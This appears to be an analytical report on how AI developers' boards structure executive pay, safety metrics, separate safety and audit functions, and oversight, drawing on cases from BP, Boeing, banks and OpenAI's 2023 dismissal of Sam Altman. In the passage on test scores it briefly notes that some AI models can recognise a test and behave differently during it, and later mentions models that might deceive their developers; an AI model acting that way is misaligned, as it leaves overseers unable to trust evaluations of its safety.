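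The bigger problem is that companies record many of these injuries themselves. Galizzi, Miesmaa and colleagues compared several sources of data at four American health care facilities. Workers had reported only 63% of serious injuries, and the official logs held a third as many cases as the compensation claims. If a bonus lowered reporting from 63% to 57%, the recorded injury rate would fall by about 10% even though just as many people got hurt.

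There is good evidence that safety bonuses can suppress injury reports. *Under-reporting of work-related disorders in the workplace* describes a company where managers aimed for zero reported injuries and safety incentives discouraged workers from reporting properly. A jury convicted a contractor's former safety manager of falsifying injury records at three nuclear plants to collect more than $2.5 million in bonuses, according to SHRM, an American association for personnel managers. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, warned that companies with inaccurate records could also escape inspections, according to Insurance Journal (2012).

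These cases show that under-reporting happens, but not how much of the average improvement it explains. A better test would compare recorded injuries with deaths and hospital admissions, which are harder to hide.

The evidence for reducing particular kinds of financial pay is somewhat better. Stock options can encourage risk-taking because their holder gains if the share price rises a lot but loses no more than the option if it falls. *CEO Risk Taking Equity Incentives and Workplace Misconduct* measures how much a chief executive gains when the share price becomes more volatile. A one-standard-deviation increase in this measure goes with 6.7% more violations of workplace rules. Violations also declined after a change in accounting rules led companies to grant fewer options.

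But *Rank-and-File Employee Stock Options and Workplace Safety* uses the same accounting change to show that options for ordinary staff reduce injuries, perhaps because experienced workers stay longer and cooperate more. The two results are compatible because a chief executive sets the budget, while ordinary staff look after one another. They suggest a board should first examine options for its most senior people.

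The stock market can create pressure even without a bonus. EHS Today's *Are Injuries Still the 'Cost of Doing Business' at Some Companies?* describes research that found injury rates 12% higher at companies that only just met or beat analysts' profit forecasts. The relationship was weaker in highly unionised industries and in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation. Making harm more expensive for the company may therefore achieve some of what boards expect from a safety bonus.

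### Bonuses at BP, Boeing and Microsoft

Companies often tie pay to safety after a disaster. The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing eleven people. BP's new chief executive, Bob Dudley, made safety, compliance and the control of operational risk the only basis for staff bonuses in the last quarter of that year. In later years, safety and operational risk counted for 30% of executive directors' annual bonuses.

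By BP's own count, its most serious leaks fell by roughly three-quarters between 2011 and 2015, though it also sold refineries and oilfields in that period and so had fewer places where leaks could occur. In 2015 the company lost $6.5 billion, but its safety results helped its chief executive, Bob Dudley, earn the maximum bonus. Shareholders cast 59% of their votes against the pay report, although the vote was advisory. A board that ties pay to safety has to be ready to defend a large bonus in a bad financial year.

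A poor safety measure can reward executives even in a year with a disaster, as happened at Transocean, which owned the rig. The company told shareholders in 2011 that it had achieved "an exemplary statistical safety record" in the year of the explosion, and it paid its executives part of their safety bonuses. The measures mostly reflected the frequency of ordinary accidents, so one catastrophe barely affected them. After a public outcry, the executives gave the money to a fund for the victims' families.

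Boeing's bonus plan already included safety when a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024. Financial results counted for 75% of the plan, and operational goals, including safety and quality, counted for 25%. After the accident, Boeing raised the weight on safety and quality to 60% in its commercial aircraft division.

These weights apply only to the annual bonus. Dave Calhoun, then Boeing's chief executive, had a target bonus of about $2.8 million for 2023, which he declined after the accident. His stock awards for that year were worth about $30 million. Safety and quality therefore determined at most $0.7 million of his pay, or about 2%. A large weight on a small bonus may have little effect on an executive who receives most of his pay in shares.

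After a government review criticised its security culture in 2024, Microsoft made security one-third of the individual-performance part of senior executives' bonuses from July of that year. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, asked the board to reduce his bonus for the previous year, and it fell from about $10.7 million to $5.2 million. His total pay still rose by 63% to $79.1 million, most of it in stock. In July 2025 attackers exploited flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software that its first repairs had not fully fixed. One breach can't show that the new bonuses failed, since nobody knows how many others they prevented.

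The small sums at stake seem typical. Gantchev, Giannetti and Hober (2024), in *Beyond ESG*, found that companies have added many environmental, social and operating measures to executive pay, but these do not appear to have a large effect on what executives receive. They think the measures mainly help shareholders to agree on pay and strategy. A safety measure added for that purpose probably won't change an executive's decision about a launch.

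### Making money matter less

The other approach is to reduce what people gain by cutting safety. Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer's *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs* (2001) gives an economic account of this approach, using a model of a founder whose customers cannot check quality before they pay. In an ordinary company, she can cut quality and keep the savings. The founder of a nonprofit cannot legally take its profits in cash, so she can enjoy them only indirectly, for example through a nicer office or an easier job.

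In a hypothetical nursing home, good care costs $900 a week per resident and poor care costs $800. Providing poor care would trouble the founder as much as losing $60. If she owns the home, she provides poor care, because the $100 saving is worth more to her than $60. If the home is a nonprofit and each dollar of surplus is worth only 50 cents to her, the saving is worth $50, which is less than $60, so she provides good care.

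Families who understand this will pay a nonprofit more. Suppose they pay $1,000 for good care and $880 for poor care. An ordinary owner earns $80 from providing poor care but loses peace of mind worth $60 to her, for a net gain of $20. A nonprofit earns $100 from providing good care, which is worth $50 to its founder. She therefore chooses to run a nonprofit even though she is mostly self-interested.

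This mechanism relies on customers who care about quality and pay more for it. Many of the people an AI model might harm are not customers, so a developer would not earn a higher price by protecting them. Weaker incentives may also make a nonprofit less careful about waste.

Nonprofit status does not always protect unmeasured work, either. In *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*, Lu found that nonprofit nursing homes responded to published scores as strongly as for-profit ones, improving on the disclosed aspects of care and getting worse on the less disclosed ones. Inspectors cited nonprofit homes for fewer deficiencies, so they may have been better overall, but they were just as willing to shift effort towards the score.

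OpenAI once used a weaker version of this idea. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and assigned anything above that to the nonprofit. An investor who put in $1 billion could receive at most $100 billion. Suppose she compares a careful strategy that would make her stake worth $80 billion with a gamble that has an even chance of making it worth $300 billion or nothing. She prefers the gamble if there is no cap, because it is worth $150 billion on average, but the cap lowers that average to $50 billion, so she prefers the careful strategy.

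The cap had no such effect on smaller gambles. If a gamble could raise her stake to only $60 billion, she would gain from every extra dollar, as an ordinary shareholder would. OpenAI replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares when it restructured in 2025.

Anthropic's founders have instead promised to give away 80% of their shares. Gerut (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*, notes that the pledges are not legally binding. Their effect on incentives also depends on how much each founder values the charities. If a donated dollar is worth *k* times as much to her as a dollar she keeps, an extra dollar of share value is worth

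0.2 + 0.8*k*

to her. If *k* is zero, the pledge removes four-fifths of her financial incentive. If *k* is 0.5, it removes two-fifths. A founder who thinks her donations will save many lives might put *k* above 1, and would then want the share price to rise even more than if she had made no pledge.

A founder can give away shares without losing influence over the company. Dario Amodei, for example, votes the shares that two charities hold, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

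### What AI developers pay their executives

Anthropic pays its seven founders equally and rewards them mainly with stock. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO's $18 Million Pay Was Mostly Stock And Options* puts Dario Amodei's total for 2025 at $17.96 million, including a salary of $654,167 and about $13.3 million in stock and options. His salary rose to $1.38 million in July 2026. Executives receive their new stock over time if they stay with the company. The only performance condition NDTV Profit reports, that the registration for the stock-market listing takes effect, is unrelated to safety. Anthropic told investors that equity aligns executives' incentives with long-term shareholder value.

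A safety bonus of ordinary size would have almost no effect compared with these holdings. Each founder has about 240 million shares, so a rise of 0.6 cents in the share price is worth more to a founder than a bonus equal to a full year's salary. If a founder put no value on the 80% she had promised to charity, a rise of 3 cents on a share price of $83 would still match that bonus.

The board could make stock depend on safety instead. In February and July 2026, according to Gerut, Anthropic granted each of the Amodeis almost 3 million stock units, worth about $244 million at the offer price. Withholding those units would cost each of them only about 1.2% of a $20 billion holding. For founders this rich, the board's power to dismiss them is probably a stronger incentive than any change it could make to their pay.

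Pay matters more for other executives and for staff. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* explains that most of Anthropic's stock units require both four years of service and the company's listing. Changing executives' bonuses would therefore not remove the pressure from staff shareholders that *Amoral Drift* describes. Anthropic's contracts add to that pressure. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for the company to revenue targets.

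The people who oversee Anthropic's executives have smaller financial stakes. Financial Express reports that outside directors will receive $100,000 a year in cash and $325,000 in stock, while the chair of the Long-Term Benefit Trust receives a fixed fee. Vas Narasimhan chairs the committee that oversees executive pay and sits on the safety and risk committee, so he is well placed to reduce an executive's award after a safety failure, if the board gives itself that power.

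Elon Musk's pay at SpaceX, xAI's parent, depends almost entirely on the company's growth. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei made US$18 million in 2025* puts his 2025 pay at $54,080. Before its listing, SpaceX granted him 1.3 billion restricted shares in two awards that both depend on its market value. One requires a value of $7.5 trillion and a colony of 1 million people on Mars, and the other requires data centres in space. Gerut estimates that the awards could be worth $650–700 billion. Neither Gerut nor The Straits Times reports any condition about the safety of AI models.

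Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, made $10.9 million in 2025, of which $8.8 million paid for his security. But he made $213.9 million by a measure that includes changes in the value of his unvested shares, so his wealth also depends heavily on the share price. Outsiders cannot yet see what OpenAI executives' awards depend on.

### Choosing a safety measure

A board that still wants to tie executive pay to AI safety could base it on the number of incidents, test scores, how quickly teams fix problems, or what outsiders find. Executives could improve their results on any of these measures without making models safer.

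| Measure | How an executive could game it | A partial remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of incidents | Monitor less, discourage reports, define incidents narrowly | Reward reporting; compare the count with anonymous staff surveys |
| Test scores | Train models on similar questions, choose easy tests | Let outsiders choose secret tests and repeat them after release |
| Speed of repair | Call serious problems minor, apply superficial fixes, leave hard cases open | Include open cases; let outsiders set the severity and retest |
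| Outsiders' findings | Restrict access, choose lenient assessors, argue over wording | Guarantee access; let assessors publish without permission |

Incident counts are probably the worst basis for a bonus, because they penalise a team for detecting incidents. Suppose a developer has 40 incidents a year and detects half of them, so it reports 20. If it halves its monitoring, it reports 10. A more careful developer might improve its models so that they cause only 30 incidents, and detect all of them, but it would then report 30, three times as many as the developer that cut its monitoring.

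Test scores are useful for comparing models if the developer cannot prepare for them. *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* reports that nursing homes improved strongly in response to inspections, but nearly all the improvement disappeared as soon as the inspectors finished. The ratings still predicted which homes were better. By analogy, a test could help a board rank two models even if both performed worse in ordinary use, but it would be a poor guide to whether either was safe enough to release. Some AI models can also recognise a test and behave differently during it.

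The developer should not assess its own work. *Under pressure* (2019) examines nursing-home ratings that were based partly on the homes' own reports. It concludes that false reporting was a strong possibility, but has no direct evidence of it.

A team measured on speed of repair can still do well after reporting many problems. But the usual average leaves out unsolved problems. If a team fixes nine easy problems in a day each and leaves a dangerous one open for 100 days, its average for completed repairs is one day, but including the open problem raises it to 10.9 days. Even an average that includes open problems covers only dangers that someone has discovered.

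Outside assessors can find more problems, but a board shouldn't simply cut executives' pay for each one, because executives would then have a reason to keep assessors away from the worst systems. It would be better to make full access for assessors a condition of any bonus, and then pay executives for repairs that the assessors have confirmed. Assessors who can publish without approval, as METR can at Anthropic, would be harder to influence.

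Directors should probably use this evidence to judge executives afterwards instead of putting it into a pay formula. They could hold back part of each stock award for several years and cancel it if someone later showed that an executive had hidden a danger or ignored a warning. American stock exchanges already require listed companies to recover bonuses that executives earned on misstated accounts, but this rule does not cover safety. A board that extended it to safety would have to establish what its executives had known and what they had done about it, but would not have to measure how safe a model was.

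## Whether one body should hold conflicting goals

A company can also protect safety work by giving it to people who don't pursue revenue. At Anthropic the same seven directors weigh all three goals, while OpenAI has a separate safety committee. The arguments for separation depend on whether a company divides the daily work, the search for evidence or the final decision.

### Dividing the work

Holmstrom and Milgrom extend their model to two equally able employees and many small tasks, some of which are easier to measure than others. They find that the employer should make only one person responsible for each task. One employee should do everything that is hard to measure, with weaker bonuses and a lighter workload, and the other should do the rest.

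The tasks are perfect substitutes in this version of the model, so an employee will drop any task with a lower bonus rate than her others. If she handles both sales and safety, a strong bonus on sales therefore requires an equally strong one on safety, which is expensive because the measure of safety is noisy.

For example, suppose ten tasks each need one unit of effort. Six have accurate measures, with a noise variance of 1, and four have poor measures, with a variance of 9. The cost of effort for an employee with *n* tasks is n²/20, so she needs a bonus rate of a = n/10 to do them all. Each task also creates a risk cost of 0.1 × a² × its noise variance.

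| Who does what | Bonus rates | Effort cost | Risk cost | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five tasks each, in any mixture | 0.5 and 0.5 | 2.50 | 1.05 | 3.55 |
| One has the four hard-to-measure tasks, the other the six easy ones | 0.4 and 0.6 | 2.60 | 0.79 | 3.39 |
| One has four easy tasks, the other has two easy and all four hard ones | 0.4 and 0.6 | 2.60 | 1.43 | 4.03 |

Compared with equal workloads, the best division of work saves less than 5%, but the worst costs 14% more. An AI developer comes close to the worst division if it makes its busiest and most highly rewarded executive responsible for both safety and sales.

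Holmstrom and Milgrom admit that their model exaggerates an employer's freedom to divide work. A factory worker can always work faster by taking less care, so an employer can't make her responsible for output and a colleague responsible for quality. Similarly, an engineer who trains a model makes hundreds of choices that affect its safety, and a separate department can't make them for her. A company also can't divide the choice of a launch date, so someone has to weigh the reasons for and against it.

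### Dividing the search for evidence

Whoever decides on a launch needs evidence for and against it. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) ask whether one investigator should look for both kinds or two opposed investigators should each look for one.

Suppose a board plans to release a model to a few customers. It will release the model widely if it sees convincing evidence of large benefits, and cancel the release if it sees convincing evidence of danger. If it sees neither, or both, it keeps to its plan. A search for either kind of evidence costs the investigator *K* and succeeds with probability *x*. The board sees whatever she finds, but if she finds nothing, it cannot tell whether she searched properly.

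If the board rewarded a single investigator for leaving the plan unchanged, she could earn the reward by doing nothing. It therefore has to pay her a reward *w* when it changes its plan. But once she has found evidence of danger, evidence of benefits would restore the original plan and cost her the reward. She searches both sides only if

2x(1 − x)·w − 2K ≥ x·w − K,

which requires w ≥ K/(x(1 − 2x)). If *x* is one half or more, no reward is large enough.

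With two advocates, the board rewards one for a wide release and the other for a cancellation. Each earns her reward, w, when she finds evidence and her opponent does not, so each will search if w ≥ K/(x(1 − x)), where K is the cost of searching and x is the probability that a search finds evidence.

If *K* is $84,000 and *x* is 0.3, the single investigator needs a reward of $700,000. She earns $294,000 on average for work that costs her $168,000. Each advocate needs only $400,000 for a win, and their average pay just covers their costs. *Partisan Advocates*, a later extension of this model, lets the employer pay for the evidence as well as the decision, and still finds partisans cheaper to hire than impartial experts.

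One drawback of using advocates is that they hide evidence that hurts their case. If a product team discovers a danger and says nothing, the board learns of it only if the safety team finds it too. A single investigator may also hide evidence, but one with no stake in the decision has less reason to. Two teams may also repeat each other's tests, which wastes researchers' time and computing power.

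The advocates also need similar resources. Suppose directors think there is a 50% chance that a model is dangerous, and the safety team finds nothing. If the team would have detected a dangerous model only 20% of the time, the directors should lower their estimate only to 44%. If it would have detected one 80% of the time, they can lower it to 17%.

Product teams at AI developers gain from a launch, so the board already has well-paid advocates for launching. If the safety team tries to be neutral, the board has advocates on only one side. But in Dewatripont and Tirole's model, advocates only supply evidence, and one neutral body decides. The model therefore supports having a strong safety team argue its case before the full board more than it supports having several boards that each pursue one goal.

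### Government agencies with several missions

In *Too Many Things to Do*, Biber (2009) applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory to American government agencies. He expects agencies to neglect hard-to-measure goals in the same way, even if their officials want what Congress wants.

Biber's main example is the Forest Service, where officials could measure timber sales more easily than the health of wildlife. In 1960 Congress passed a law directing the agency to manage the national forests for recreation, water and wildlife as well as timber. But the agency kept favouring timber for many years and was slow even to collect information about the other goals. It changed mainly in the later 1980s and 1990s, after it hired from a wider range of professions and faced pressure from lawsuits over endangered species. Biber acknowledges that Congress had also asked for higher timber sales when it set the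 agency's budget. A board sends executives a similar message if it adopts a safety policy and then spends its meetings asking about revenue.

*Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan, 2012) tests the idea on a much larger group, using the White House budget office's ratings of how well programmes at 144 agencies met their goals between 2002 and 2008. The 38 agencies that combined regulation with other work averaged 47.9 out of 100, compared with 56.9 for the other 106. The gap was about 9.5 points when Carrigan allowed for funding and compared agencies within the same department.

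However, the mixed agencies had not sacrificed regulation to their other work, as their regulatory programmes averaged 49.0 and their other programmes 48.2. These scores are more consistent with Dewatripont and colleagues' finding that several missions weaken an official's incentives overall than with the theory that effort moves from one task to another. Staff at the mixed agencies were also slightly less likely to say they understood how their work related to the agency's goals.

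The ratings are imperfect. Agencies with conservative reputations scored higher, perhaps because George W. Bush's administration assigned the scores. An agency can also meet all its stated goals while neglecting a danger they don't cover. Congress may also give several missions to the agencies with the hardest problems, in which case splitting those agencies would not close the gap.

### Three attempts to fix a conflict

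The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics in the 1960s and early 1970s said it neglected strict safety rules. They had good evidence by 1972, when some of the agency's own researchers testified at public hearings that they doubted its emergency cooling standards. Congress split the agency in 1974, and a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission began work in January 1975.

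Four years later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission concluded that the new regulator, with its existing organisation, staff and attitudes, could not ensure an acceptable level of safety. It also found traces of the AEC's promotional outlook. Many of the regulator's officials had come from the AEC, and their habits had changed more slowly than the mission Congress gave them. The regulator became stricter after the accident, so it is hard to credit the split itself for that change.

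The Minerals Management Service sold offshore drilling leases, collected the government's share of the revenue and regulated safety. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion in 2010, a government review found that the agency had about 55 inspectors for some 3,000 facilities in the Gulf of Mexico. The agency's rules also did not require the pressure test that the rig's crew misread shortly before the explosion. The Interior Department moved revenue collection to a new office in October 2010 and separated leasing from safety regulation a year later.

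Carrigan agrees that conflicting goals can harm an agency, but argues that political and public preferences also shape what it neglects. Three weeks before the Deepwater Horizon explosion, President Obama had announced plans to open new areas to offshore drilling. A separate safety agency would have answered to the same president. In 2016, the Government Accountability Office reported that the new safety bureau still had long-standing weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement. An AI developer's safety committee could have the same problem if the people who want rapid growth appoint its members.

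The Federal Aviation Administration had to promote air travel as well as keep it safe. After a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida in 1996, killing 110 people, Congress changed the law so that the agency had to encourage the safety of air commerce instead of its growth. But Congress did not split the agency, and Biber points out that in 2009 the law still required it to encourage the development of civil aeronautics.

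The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the work of approving the company's own aircraft. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. Congressional investigators later documented cases in which FAA managers overruled their own technical experts after Boeing objected.

But American passenger airlines had no crash that killed more than one person between February 2009 and January 2025, so an agency with several goals can evidently do very well on safety. This is easier in aviation because crashes are public and airlines report many smaller incidents. The serious neglect occurred in the approval of new designs, where outsiders could see much less. Directors of AI developers have evidence about safety that is more like what the FAA had for a new design than what it had for routine flights.

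These three cases do not show that a split reliably fixes neglect. Biber adds that a split is often impractical. If one agency ran logging in a forest and another ran recreation, they would need a third to settle their disputes over the same land, and that third agency would face the original conflict. A board that gave capability, safety and revenue to three separate bodies would likewise need someone to settle their disputes over launch dates.

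Biber suggests leaving the decision with one agency and giving a second agency a role in it. The second agency can comment on the decision, like a lobbyist, or have the power to block it, like a regulator. For example, other agencies must consult the Fish and Wildlife Service, which enforces limits on harm to endangered species. He expects blocking power to achieve more than comments, but also to cause more disputes and lawsuits. OpenAI's committee has blocking power when it reviews a release.

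### Risk officers at banks

Banks provide better evidence on separate safety functions inside companies. Traders can earn large bonuses by taking risks that usually pay off but occasionally cause enormous losses, so banks employ risk managers to restrain them.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed American bank holding companies that held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007. They built an index of how strong and independent each bank's risk function was. It combines six facts:

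- whether the bank has a chief risk officer
- whether that person is an executive officer
- whether that person is among the five highest-paid executives
- how the officer's pay, without stock and options, compares with the chief executive's total pay
- whether an independent director on the board's risk committee has experience in banking or finance
- whether that committee meets more often than average

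Banks with a higher index in 2005 and 2006 had smaller losses on their worst trading days, fewer bad loans, and higher profits and share returns during the crisis years of 2007 and 2008. An earlier draft, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), covered 74 banks and found that those with a high index in 2006 held fewer of the privately issued mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis.

Appointing a risk officer was not enough. All of the banks had one by 2008, when the crisis was at its worst, up from only 40% in 1994. Over the whole period, the officer was among the five highest-paid executives in only about a fifth of the annual observations. In about 69% of those observations, no independent director on the risk committee had worked in finance. The authority and knowledge of the people who oversee risk seem to matter more than whether the post exists.

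Cautious banks may both take fewer risks and respect their risk managers more. Ellul and Yerramilli find some support for this, since banks that had large losses in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk functions over the following decade, which suggests that a bank's culture is slow to change. But stronger risk functions are still associated with lower risk when they compare each bank with itself over time, and their further tests suggest that changes in a bank's appetite for risk can't explain all of this relationship.

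An AI developer could easily collect similar facts about its head of safety, but it should not copy the pay measure too literally. The index leaves out stock and options, so it measures the risk officer's status rather than her stake in the share price. Giving a head of safety the same stock awards as the head of sales would raise her status but also give her a reason to favor launching a product.

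### A board without safety reports

Boeing had engineers responsible for safety, but its directors had no regular way to hear from them. After the 737 MAX crashes, shareholders sued the directors for failing to monitor the company. The shareholders had already obtained internal documents, including board minutes, so they could describe what the directors had and hadn't discussed.

According to the Boeing shareholders' complaint, no board committee had direct responsibility for aircraft safety, and the audit committee dealt mainly with financial risks. The board had no regular time to discuss safety, and no rule required managers to report on it. Some employees had raised concerns about the aircraft before the crashes, but managers did not pass those concerns on to the directors. In September 2021 the Delaware Court of Chancery allowed the main claim to proceed.

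The directors settled two months later for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid, so no trial tested the allegations. Boeing also agreed to add a director with safety experience and appoint an ombudsperson for employees who do certification work for the FAA.

Boeing's board had already made larger changes in 2019. It created a safety committee, and the company's engineers began to report to the chief engineer instead of to the heads of its businesses. This gave safety staff a route to the board that bypassed the people responsible for sales. Dangerous mistakes could still happen in the factory, as became clear when a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in January 2024. A month later, experts convened by the FAA described a disconnect between senior managers and other employees over safety culture.

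### Internal audit at AI developers

In *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2023), Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, proposes that AI developers divide risk management the way banks already do. The roles are much like those in the European code of practice. Product teams manage their own risks, a separate risk function challenges them, and an internal audit team checks both. The auditors are independent of senior management and report directly to the board.

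In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024), Schuett expects internal auditors to find risk controls that do not work, inform directors more accurately and receive reports from whistleblowers. He warns that audits slow a company down, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that the benefits depend on the auditors' ability.

Internal auditors could reduce the main drawback of having opposed advocates, which is that each side may withhold evidence that hurts its case. Suppose a product team runs 20 safety tests and shows the board only the 18 that went well. The risk function may never find the two dangerous results. An auditor with access to the test logs only has to notice that two results are missing, which is much easier than rediscovering the danger. She could check the risk function's evidence in the same way. Her pay should not depend on the launch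 decision, and the board's committee should appoint and dismiss her.

The controls that six companies promised in the White House accord resemble Schuett's three lines, with an outside auditor added. Internal auditors have the advantage of working at the company all year, while some outside assessors have access for only a few weeks. But internal auditors are still employees, and many would own shares unless the company paid them differently.

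Some of Schuett's model transfers poorly from banking. A bank's auditor can compare a trader's positions with a fixed limit, but there is no equally settled standard for judging whether a model might deceive its developers. An AI developer's auditors can verify that a team ran a test and reported it honestly, but they may be unable to judge whether it was the right test. The developer would need to hire some auditors with AI research experience, and they would be expensive because product teams want the same people.

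### When separation isolates safety staff

Critics of separation argue that people outside a project learn about problems late and are easier for managers to ignore. OpenAI's experience supports the second concern. In July 2023 it created a "superalignment" team to work on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, but did not give the team control over it. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned in May 2024 and said the team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then dissolved the team.

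The 2010 debate over whether the Federal Reserve should keep supervising banks concerned information. Some members of Congress wanted to take supervision away from the central bank because they thought it might neglect this work or hide banks' problems to protect its reputation for monetary policy. As Carrigan recounts, Ben Bernanke, then its chairman and now an Anthropic trustee, was among those who replied that the Federal Reserve's knowledge and expertise made it uniquely qualified to oversee large banks. Supporters added that contact with banks improved its monetary policy. Congress left supervision with the Federal Reserve but created a separate vice chair for it.

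Carrigan's research helps explain this compromise. He argues that two goals can conflict even when work towards them requires close coordination, and that separating staff within an agency reduces confusion but makes coordination harder. At an AI developer, the researchers who train a model know where its weaknesses are likely to be, but safety staff in another building might receive only the finished model and a summary.

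Suppose safety staff inside a product team notice 60% of serious problems but report only half of those to the board, because the head of product controls their careers. The board would learn of 30% of serious problems. A separate team might report 90% of the problems it notices but notice only 30%, so the board would learn of 27%. If safety staff stayed in the product team but the head of safety decided their pay and promotion, they might notice 60% and report 90% of those, so the board would learn of 54%.

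These percentages are invented, but Boeing applied the same principle in 2019, when its engineers kept working on the same aircraft under a different boss. Safety staff who work with a product team every day still become friends with its members, and may come to share their hopes for a launch. A company could limit this by rotating safety staff between projects, although with each move it would lose some of their knowledge of a particular model.

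## Whether boards use their powers when it is costly

Good safety staff are of little use if the board won't act on their warnings when doing so would lose the company sales, employees or investors. The public record of such decisions at AI developers contains only one dismissal of a chief executive, a few delayed releases and several pauses in training. In most of these cases, outsiders cannot tell whether directors or managers made the choice.

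### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members, including Altman and Greg Brockman. The other four could dismiss Altman by majority vote, and no investor could stop them. Much of the evidence about why they dismissed him comes from the 2026 trial of a lawsuit by Musk, an early funder of OpenAI who now runs a competitor.

Helen Toner, one of the four directors, testified that they acted on a pattern of behaviour, not a single event. She said the pattern concerned Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). The directors had also been poorly informed for some time. Toner learned about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised that nobody had told her, according to courtroom reporting by Robertson and Lopatto (2026,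 *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*).

The directors got much of their detailed evidence from two executives. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, wrote a 52-page memo for the three directors who did not work at OpenAI. Most or all of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. In recorded testimony, she said Altman told different people opposite things and was at times deceptive, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

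Nobody seems to have checked the memo thoroughly. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October 2025, Sutskever said he did not speak to several people the memo named as witnesses, and recalled no discussion with other directors about doing so. One section accused Altman of lying about a colleague's view of an internal safety review. Sutskever conceded he did not know whether the model, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through that review, or whether Altman had wanted it to. He still believed Murati's account, but said he had learned the importance of first-hand knowledge.

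Sutskever kept the memo from Altman because he expected Altman to make the discussions "disappear". He had considered dismissing Altman for at least a year and waited until most directors were no longer obviously friendly with him. The secrecy protected the plan but made it harder for directors to test the accusations or prepare staff, investors and Microsoft for the news. Sutskever called the process rushed, blamed the board's inexperience, and said he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

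The four directors signed the dismissal on 16 November and named Murati interim chief executive. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, uses the trial exhibits to describe what happened next. Toner testified that Murati would not stay on unless the board legitimised its decision, and seemed uninterested in telling her team that her own complaints had contributed to it. Within days, Murati was the first to sign a letter in which nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. The directors had relied on one executive for both their evidence and their succession plan without making sure she would defend the decision in public.

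The directors tried to hold out by replacing Murati with an outsider, Emmett Shear, and briefly discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever opposed the merger, and the talks ended over practical obstacles that he could not identify. He then signed the staff letter to try to save the company. Altman returned five days after his dismissal, and three of the four directors lost their seats.

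It is less clear that the directors were choosing safety over growth. The accusations against Altman concerned safety processes, his stake in OpenAI's startup fund and how he ran the company. Murati said her concerns were entirely about management. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, a law firm's review attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust and not to worries about product safety. But directors who learn about safety mainly from the chief executive cannot oversee it if they don't believe him, so Altman's candour mattered for safety whatever their immediate motive.

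The trial did not settle who was right. Altman testified that he was honest and trustworthy. After three weeks of evidence, a nine-person advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed his claims on 18 May, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jury did not rule on Musk's complaint that OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit structure, according to Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) and Bloomberg Law's report on the appeal, *Musk v. Altman Fight Heads to Appeal With Core Claims Untested*.

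The testimony was given under oath, but it is contested, and some witnesses had interests of their own. Sutskever, for example, still had a financial interest in OpenAI when he was deposed, and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers.

### Why the formal power failed

Unilever defeated the directors of Ben & Jerry's partly through its legal powers as owner, but Altman's supporters had no such powers over OpenAI's board. Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, attributes failures of this kind to informal control, which comes from having something a startup cannot do without.

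Investors have leverage over a startup's board because they usually pay in stages and can refuse the next payment. A refusal also makes other investors suspicious, so the startup may struggle to replace the money. Large technology companies have leverage when they supply computing power as well as money. A founder may have it too, if staff and investors came because of her. At OpenAI, Altman, the investors, Microsoft and the employees were all pressing for Altman's return within a few days of the board firing him.

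Weiss uses a numerical example to show why even a guardian who cares only about the public may give in. Suppose a startup's product would be worth *V* to society as it stands, and *V* + 10 with an extra safety feature. An investor threatens to close the company unless it releases the product immediately. Closing the company would be worth zero to society.

Without the threat, the guardian would add the feature and release the product if *V* + 10 is above zero. Under the threat, she releases the product without the feature if *V* is above zero and otherwise lets the company close.

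| *V* | Choice without the threat | Choice under the threat | Loss to society |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −15 | No release (0) | Company closes (0) | 0 |
| −5 | Release with the feature (5) | Company closes (0) | 5 |
| 5 | Release with the feature (15) | Release without the feature (5) | 10 |

The guardian gives in when the product is worth having even without the feature. Weiss concludes that giving in doesn't prove she was corrupt or insincere. Only a guardian who cared solely about minimising risk could ignore the threat, and she would also block products that do more good than harm.

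The investor might be bluffing. If the guardian refuses and the investor carries out the threat with probability *r*, her expected result is (1 − r)(V + 10). When *V* is positive, she should refuse if this is greater than *V*, which means

r < 10/(V + 10).

If *V* is 5, she should give in only if she thinks the threat has more than a two-thirds chance of being real. If *V* is 40, that threshold falls to one-fifth. A guardian who believes her company does a great deal of good is therefore easier to threaten.

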